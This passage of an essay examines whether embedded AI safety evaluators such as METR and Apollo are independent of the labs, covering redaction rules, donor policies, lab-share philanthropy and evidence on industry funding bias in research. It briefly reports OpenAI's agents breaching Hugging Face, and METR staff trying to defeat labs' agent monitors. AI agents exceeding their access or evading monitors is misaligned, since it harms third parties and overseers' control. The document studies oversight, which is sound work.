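| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, plus restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

The restriction on employees' statements could matter a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of the rule. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that engineers switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the employee said. However,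 OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx valued conversations with staff because "they tell you what you're missing". If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

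Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment, but he was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. He was least convinced by Goodfire's role, which looked to him like contract work. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is odd for a company to assess a lab that recently tried to buy it.

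Security is a reasonable ground for some of the limits, because an outsider with full access could leak what they see, and hackers target evaluators too. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at the organization in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believed that no sensitive information had been reached. Security could justify requiring approved devices and background checks, but it is a weaker reason to stop an assessor from reporting what an employee said.

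### When METR criticised its host

METR's work on Anthropic is the best available evidence of what an embedded evaluator can publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment METR carried out between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

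METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as high. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. NPR reported that the findings prompted calls for new regulation because they suggested that leading companies might be getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI without people.

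In a companion document, METR compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report from August said that AI was speeding up this work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

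The public wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would probably have assumed the figure was well below the threshold, and only someone who had seen the private report could point out the problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

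METR had questioned Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the equivalent part of an earlier risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In October it reviewed another section of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described METR as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. The same newsletter reprinted a message in which Amodei told a different critic that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not receive harsh criticism almost every day.

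METR has also examined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, whose researchers spent six days investigating on its premises. METR staff have also tried to defeat the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. They spent three weeks at Anthropic in March and three at OpenAI in October, where a Redwood employee joined them. METR says they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises are too few for a proper comparison, but they don't suggest that METR goes easier on Anthropic.

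Anthropic's control over the evidence is a more serious limitation than any reluctance METR has shown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one METR should have preferred.

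In this case, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the narrow redactions it described in October. The work started two months before that announcement, so METR may have done it under older terms. Redactions don't have to remove so much from an evaluator's report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In that report, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

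Some researchers think that publishing conclusions without evidence is a mistake even if the evaluator is honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people were talking about auditing the labs before the science was ready. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra argued that researchers can't develop safety standards if they can't see the basis for the judgements they rely on. If that is right, replacing METR with a less conflicted evaluator would solve only part of the problem.

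### The case against METR

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges thought the company should at least have given a professional auditor contractually enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

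METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that many such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR's openness is helpful, but readers can learn from it only that a bias is possible, not how large it is.

The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Gyges put METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models. Nolan reported that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so the six embedded METR evaluators amount to one for every 830 or so. Six people could perhaps check a few important claims well, but they could not follow the whole company's work. Anthropic could comply fully with the agreement and still make its riskiest decisions where the evaluators weren't looking.

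Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's acceleration. Those findings count against the idea that friendship would keep METR quiet. But they fit the complaint about power fairly well, because METR could tell the public about Anthropic's redactions but could not overrule them.

Being able to announce that a lab withheld important evidence still gives an evaluator some leverage, because the lab risks looking as if it has something to hide. This works best when several labs give similar access, because readers can then compare them. It would not work against a lab that was willing to accept the embarrassment or that declined the next assessment. Laws that require audits would stop labs from declining.

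### Who pays the evaluators?

METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives. It told Transformer in March 2026 that it also refuses donations from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about managing risk, and that it had turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Its policy used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on a forum that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page.

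The labs do give METR free use of their models, and METR discloses that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Labs normally charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Gyges objected that tokens are the labs' main product, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth isn't financially independent. However, METR can't pay salaries with tokens, and it would need the models anyway to test them. The gift makes METR more dependent on access than on money, though free tokens are harder to defend for general research than for evaluations.

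METR seems well placed to refuse money it doesn't want. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, or roughly $2 million for each of its 35 or so staff. If each person costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), that would cover the current team for about four years. METR plans to expand, so the money will not last that long, but a threat from any single donor should not worry it much. Losing access to a lab would be harder to make up for, because no other source can replace the lab's own records.

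Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large labs, according to Transformer. It publishes every contribution of $70,000 or more. Its *Funders* page lists about $26 million from Coefficient in 2026, including $22.7 million for general support in October. That general support would be about a third of the three-year total Coefficient announced for the group. Much of Epoch's work uses public data and doesn't require it to judge whether a particular company is safe. A lab's payment to Epoch may therefore be less worrying than a payment to METR, although labs do care how their models rank on benchmarks.

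The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from frontier lab employees by March, so outsiders can't tell in advance which donations they would refuse. The groups might still refuse some, and MIRI's staff are not known for pleasing the labs.

METR's ban also covers employees, so it doesn't obviously cover outside shareholders, or money that an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers decide where it goes. Gyges raised a similar concern about $10 million that METR received from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the money to reach METR but admitted having no proof. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14%.

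### The coming money from lab shares

These rules will soon matter much more, because people at the labs have promised to give away enormous sums. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each held roughly 1.8% of the company, so the pledged share of Anthropic is

7 × 1.8% × 80% ≈ 10.1%.

At the February valuation of $380 billion, the founders' combined pledge was worth about $38 billion. It was worth $177 billion at the first-day value of $1.76 trillion and $101 billion at the late-November value of about $1 trillion. Forbes made its estimate before the listing, and any shares Anthropic has issued since would have reduced the founders' percentages. If each founder's stake were 0.1 percentage points smaller, the combined pledge would fall by about $5.6 billion at a company value of $1 trillion.

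Employees have pledged shares too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, so someone who gave $1 million in shares could direct $4 million. In October, Anthropic promised to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. However, Anthropic intends to keep much of its AI safety research in-house, and it listed AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Most of the 5% may therefore never reach safety nonprofits.

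The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI. Olson put the stake at $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $221 billion. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so it controls the lab while funding groups that might want to criticise it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and hear its complaints about access.

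Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, tried in May to add up these fortunes. TNW reported an estimate of about $370 billion in charitable assets for the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees combined. Paying out 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has directed in its history. Berger considers a similar figure plausible if both companies go public, though he notes that it is less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

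Even a small share of this money would change the field of AI safety if it went there. Five per cent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, almost exactly Manifund's estimate of all AI safety philanthropy in 2026. The Associated Press reported that nonprofits were already preparing to expand (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*).

### Budgets that follow the share price

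Ransohoff's $37 billion figure depends heavily on the companies' valuations. She noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Doubling the assets to $740 billion would produce $74 billion a year at the same 10% payout rate, so donors would have to pay out about 13.5% a year to reach $100 billion. If valuations halved instead, the 10% rate would produce $18.5 billion.

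The next table applies this to the founders' pledges alone, assuming for illustration that the founders give away 10% of the pledged value each year and that 10% of that goes to AI safety.

| Value of Anthropic | Pledged by founders | Given each year | To AI safety each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $101 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
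| $1.76 trillion | $177 billion | $17.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $2 trillion | $202 billion | $20.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the fall in Anthropic's value during its first days of trading would have cut yearly funding for AI safety by about $770 million without any funder changing its mind. That is over 40% of what the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

TNW concluded that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just when checking them becomes more important. This could well happen, since a lab short of money may cut its safety staff or release models with less testing, and a serious accident could itself cause shares to fall. But a crash might also slow AI development by making it harder for labs to pay for bigger models, which would leave evaluators with less to check. A group that had hired 100 people counting on the pledges would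 be in trouble either way.

Donors could avoid much of this by selling some shares early. A donor who sold $3 billion of shares at the first-day price and held the proceeds in cash could pay out $300 million a year for ten years, whatever happened to Anthropic. But the donor would give up the chance of a larger fortune, and many of Anthropic's employees expect the company to keep growing. Transformer reported in March that would-be buyers were struggling to find staff who wanted to sell.

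Selling would also end the conflict of interest that comes with holding a lab's shares. Until then, a safety group hoping for some of the founders' money would have reason to hesitate to publish anything that might lower their price, even if no donor ever complained.

### Will donors spare their employer?

An Effective Altruism Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expected groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the money from Anthropic shares. Groups that run evaluations for Anthropic's safety policy, do alignment research or design practical rules seemed much more likely to benefit.

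A nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's safety claims could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from Anthropic's employees to pay its salaries. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy recommended that companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

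One reply is that the donors are individuals who disagree with each other. Thousands of people will have money to give, and some of them share the worries that led Coxon to resign. Private donors can also support lobbying or controversial campaigns that a large foundation would avoid. If even a few hundred employees chose for themselves where to give, the field might have a wider range of funders than it has had under Coefficient. But many are busy and new to philanthropy, so they may defer to Coefficient or Longview, which both offer to advise them.

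Anthropic employees' political donations are a small early sign of independence from their employer. By March, they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. These donors were willing to support people who want to regulate Anthropic, but they were hardly defying the company, which had itself given $20 million to a group that backs Bores and another of the four. Donations to groups that want Anthropic to stop training new models would be better evidence of independence.

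The other reply is that the money is worth having even if it comes with a bias. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 10% of the field's present $1.85 billion funds work that labs would rather nobody did, and that new donors add $1 billion a year but put only 2% of it into such work. Spending on unwelcome work rises from $185 million to $205 million, but its share of the total falls from 10% to about 7%. Someone who cares about the absolute amount should welcome the donors, but a critic who thinks the other $980 million would draw the best researchers away from unwelcome work, or reassure politicians that the labs have safety under control, could reasonably conclude that the field would be worse off.

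Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, took a middle position. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than global poverty. But he thought they would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless something held the whole industry accountable. The founders' pledges are also unenforceable, though Wenar expected most of the donors to keep them.

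### "On Anthropic's payroll"

The most hostile critics think this money has already turned safety groups into servants of Anthropic's shareholders. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation and described METR as being "on Anthropic's payroll". The argument is that Good Ventures holds a large Anthropic stake that came from Moskovitz and also funds most of the groups that warn about AI. When the shares rise, these groups can hire more people and issue louder warnings. The warnings create demand for regulation and evaluators, which helps Anthropic. On this view, METR therefore can't risk saying anything that would hurt the company.

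METR is a poor example for this argument. It takes no cash from Anthropic, and even Gyges, who considers it badly conflicted, thinks it has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient. It also published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration and redactions two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which an organisation trying to protect the share price would be unlikely to do. Investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but they had less reason to welcome the finding that its public risk report had understated how close it was to a threshold.

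Bass's argument fits groups that rely on Coefficient's grants somewhat better, since a lasting rise in Anthropic's shares could increase how much Good Ventures can give. But Coefficient was funding warnings about AI years before Anthropic existed, and some of the loudest warnings now come from people who want to shut the company down. A theory in which both praise and condemnation serve Anthropic is hard to test, because no statement by a safety group could count against it.

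The accusation can do damage even if it is false. The forum user who worried about hesitant donors also warned that critics could easily portray groups funded by AI wealth as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". A politician who wanted to dismiss an evaluator's findings would only need to name its donors. METR can respond by pointing to the donations it refuses, but groups without a published rule lack a comparable defense.

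## What do studies show about funding and research findings?

To find out whether money changed a safety group's work, researchers have to know more than who funded it. They have to compare work that different funders paid for, and they have done this most thoroughly in medicine. They look for influence on topics, meaning the questions scientists ask, and on results, meaning the answers scientists report to the same question. A drug company that pays scientists to study exercise instead of its drug's side effects is influencing topics. If its trials of the drug have more favorable results than other people's trials of the same drug, it may be influencing results.

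### Drug trials

The standard summary of the medical evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

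The table shows how much more often each outcome occurred in company-sponsored studies. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones did.

| Outcome | Papers | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
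| The findings on harms favoured the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| The conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

Cochrane rated the evidence on how sponsorship relates to findings about whether products worked as moderate in quality, and the evidence on how it relates to studies' conclusions as low. Four papers covered harms, too few to show whether sponsored studies played them down.

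The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they followed them up. They did better at concealing who had received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only the methods would probably have missed the bias. A grantmaker in AI safety could make the same mistake by asking experts whether a paper is technically sound and taking a yes as reassurance.

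These comparisons can't show that the money caused the difference, because a company may pay to test only the drugs it already expects to work. Oostrom (2024) avoided this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

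Oostrom studied trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics and found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. She found no sign that companies had rigged the dose, the length of the trial or the choice of patients. Most of the gap arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Companies also test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones, so simply comparing sponsored and independent trials gives a misleading estimate of the effect of sponsorship.

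Other studies suggest that the effect varies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* examined 409 trials with company funding. In the 2019–2022 data, results favored the company's product in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have reduced the effect, or companies may share the cost of different kinds of trials than the ones they fund alone. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of the question. Five found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to report positive results, and six did not. The six included the only two studies that had searched for trials systematically.

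A comparison like Oostrom's is rarely possible in AI safety because two groups seldom test the same method on the same model, whereas many drug trials have tested the same pair of pills. Studies of technology research have therefore mostly counted financial ties and topics.

### Social media research

Social media research resembles AI safety research in that scientists often need a company's permission to get the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or written papers with their staff. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could see any sign of one in only 20% of the papers.

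The 49% includes some weak connections, such as a single author having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee. But the ties were strongest among the most prominent people. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. Academic editors were also more likely than authors to have a tie (34% against 21%).

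Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. This is what we would expect if companies preferred research on problems caused by users over research on problems caused by their products.

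The study can't show how the pattern arose. Companies may have persuaded scientists to change topics, or they may have picked scientists who already studied misinformation, as in the selection model of drug research. The study also measured only topics, so we don't know whether company-backed papers on misinformation reached different conclusions from independent ones.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) gave examples of how companies can skew the research record without fraud, by burying awkward internal studies, publishing favourable ones, or choosing a design that is unlikely to find harm. Meta's researchers, for instance, once accepted a benefit to well-being as significant at a threshold of 10%. A later collaboration with Meta found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. After correcting for the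 number of things it had tested, the team got a significance value of 7.6% and treated the effect as not significant, though it would have passed the earlier 10% threshold.

Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the election study may simply have been the better one. Critics also chose these examples, which can show that a company could bend results this way but not how often it happens.

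### What AI companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting AI safety topics by institution. It draws on papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. An AI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

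Their best-known finding is that only 4% of companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of universities' (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These are percentages of all the generative AI papers in the sample, not just the safety papers. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%.

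The counts for each area show where the gap between 4% and 6% comes from:

| Area | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| False statements and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
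| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without medicine and misinformation, the totals are about 3.2% for universities and 3.5% for companies, so the difference disappears. Universities may publish more on medicine because they have medical schools. Companies published twice as large a share as universities on false statements and coding errors, which are embarrassing but also put customers off. This fits the idea that companies study the failures they need to fix to sell a product, rather than avoiding every subject that makes them look bad.

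The counts are rough. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words like "clinician" and "sycophancy", so they would have missed relevant papers that used other words. They also didn't count what companies learn about their products but never publish. Some cells contain only a few papers.

Strauss and colleagues did find a clearer difference within safety research. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left work on bias largely to universities. Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives more weight to extinction than to harm to today's users. Many critics of Coefficient make the opposite complaint, that too little money goes to people who want to prevent extinction by stopping the labs. Both sides can therefore see the same list of topics as capture, because they disagree about what researchers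 should study.

A more important limit here is that the comparison is between companies and universities, with no separate group for nonprofits such as METR and Redwood. It therefore can't show whether a grant from Coefficient moves a nonprofit's research towards or away from the companies' topics.

Company and university researchers also overlap. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the affiliations on 58,687 papers about natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. About 28% had at least one author from a company, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but stressed that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it. They did not check whether these papers differed from others in topic or findings.

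### Do company-funded papers get more attention?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* used a more direct measure, the funders that researchers thank in their papers. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mostly to compare those of 2018 to 2022. To check whether other AI researchers favour company-funded work, the study introduced the Citation Preference Ratio:

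Ratio = citations a group of papers received / (all citations × the group's share of papers)

A ratio of 1 means a group gets the number of citations its share of the papers would predict. For example, 4,801 of the papers (9.6%) had company funding. If AI papers made 10,000 citations in all, we would expect about 964 to go to company-funded papers. If those papers got 1,200, their ratio would be about 1.24. Their actual ratio rose over the period and passed 1 by 2021.

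The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. One innocent explanation for the gap is that companies publish widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, and many users cite the papers that introduced them.

The study's other headline figure exaggerates the difference. The study reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. But the citation threshold for each group was that group's own h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893 because that group was larger.

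The paper's title also describes company-funded work as more insular and more focused on recent research. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the other groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own papers. Company-funded papers cited work averaging 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks. Neither finding gives much support to the idea that company money has cut researchers off from the rest of the field.

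Overall, the correlation between type of funding and citations was 0.133. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which means that funding type accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% the study reports. The data end in 2022. They also group governments with charitable foundations, so they can't show the effect of philanthropic funding alone. Citations also don't measure whether a finding is correct.

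### Is AI research like tobacco research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. The Abdallas ask readers to imagine 10,000 health researchers at a conference paid for largely by tobacco companies, an allusion to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The Abdallas also found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

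This argument by analogy shows that technology companies have had similar opportunities to influence scientists, but it doesn't show that they have had a similar effect. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Nobody appears to have made the equivalent comparison for research on AI risk.

The analogy fits some of the industry's behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They point out that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties, including Meta's vice-president of AI research. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but a policymaker would want to know about those ties.

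The tobacco comparison fits much less well on the central question of whether the product is dangerous. Tobacco companies denied that smoking caused cancer, but leaders of AI labs often warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. They then present themselves as the people most likely to build it safely, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". The conclusion that best suits a lab may be that AI is very dangerous but the lab has the danger under control. If so, counting how many lab-funded papers report a danger would not reveal the bias. We would need to know how often those papers conclude that the lab's own precautions are good enough.

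Tobacco companies also paid for research into other causes of disease, such as asbestos, to draw attention away from cigarettes. Some critics think research on extinction risk does the same for AI companies by distracting from the harm that chatbots do now. Others think work on making chatbots polite and reliable distracts from extinction risk. Both could be right about particular projects, but the tobacco analogy fits both arguments, so we can't use it to decide which research is the distraction.

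AI labs can restrict outside research in a way cigarette companies couldn't. Doctors could count smokers and deaths without a company's permission, but outsiders can't study an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for optimistic claims than for claims about the downsides. If these accounts are accurate, the effect resembles the publication bias Oostrom found in drug trials, but it influences which topics people study as well as which results they publish.

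### Studies of the AI safety field itself

Social scientists have described how the AI safety community works, but have not measured how its funders affect it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, examines web forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the community through a forum, take a job on its advice, and later write papers that the same forum discusses. A shared belief could plausibly spread this way with or without pressure from a funder.

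Donors and labs were close even before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff describe the movement as led by an elite rather than by the public. This history makes shared assumptions more likely, but it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of people knowing and agreeing with each other.

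*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI safety and ethics researchers neglect studies with human subjects, such as experiments on how chatbots affect users. It draws on a survey of 93 people in these fields and interviews with 17. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Training also mattered, since technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked less often with people from other disciplines.

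These answers suggest a practical explanation for some of the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and many AI researchers never learned to run them. A funder could cause such a gap by offering short grants, even if it had no objection to the topic. But about 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, so the results may not apply to nonprofits that depend on grants. It is also easier for people to report a lack of money than to notice that a funder's preferences have changed their own.

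No known published study isolates the effect of Coefficient or any other philanthropic funder on what AI safety researchers find. There doesn't seem to be a count of topics by funder either. One reason is that large grants often cover a group's general costs, which makes them hard to match to particular papers. Another is that Coefficient funds so much of the field that few similar groups without its funding are left for comparison.

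### Testing the effect on topics

Researchers could use two sudden changes in funding to avoid this problem. The collapse of FTX in 2022 removed a large donor for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grantees' research. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, though it had relaxed that policy by October 2025. Researchers could compare groups that relied on each funder with similar groups that didn't.

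They would start by listing each group's papers, reports and funded projects for the two years before and after a change. People who didn't know the authors or funders would sort the work by topic. They would also rate how controversial each project was and how much trouble it could cause a frontier lab. The estimated effect is

(after − before, affected groups) − (after − before, other groups).

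Suppose, with invented numbers, that work unwelcome to labs falls from 30% to 18% of output in the groups that lost the funder and from 28% to 25% in the others. The drops are 12 and 3 percentage points, so the estimated effect of losing the funder is −9 points. Subtracting the change in the other groups removes anything that affected all groups equally. This matters for 2022 because ChatGPT, which drew much of the field towards language models, came out in the same month that FTX went bankrupt.

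The method only works if the two sets of groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. FTX may have favoured young or unusual groups that would have changed direction anyway. Checking whether the two sets followed similar trends in earlier years would help, but many of the groups were too new for that.

For the 2024 change, a useful test is whether Good Ventures' grantees dropped controversial topics that it had never excluded, as Habryka suspected. If they did, and returned to those topics after the policy relaxed, fear of losing grants would be a good explanation. A decline in groups' work on shrimp after Good Ventures stopped paying for it would prove little.

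The results could point in several directions:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Affected groups move towards the remaining funder's preferred topics, and others don't | Funding changes the questions that groups ask |
| Groups keep their topics, but those with unusual topics close | Funding selects groups without changing anyone's mind |
| Both sets of groups change in the same way | Something else moved the whole field |
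| Grantees drop all kinds of controversial work | The funder's dislike of controversy spreads to its grantees |
| Grantees drop work that threatens labs but keep equally controversial work that doesn't | Funding favours the labs, as the charge of capture predicts |

To distinguish groups that changed their minds from groups that closed, researchers would have to track the closed groups' staff into their next jobs. Otherwise they would study only the groups that stayed open and could miss most of the effect of funding.

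The field's size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that the change in each group's share of unwelcome work varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A standard formula for the number of groups needed on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold, is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d².

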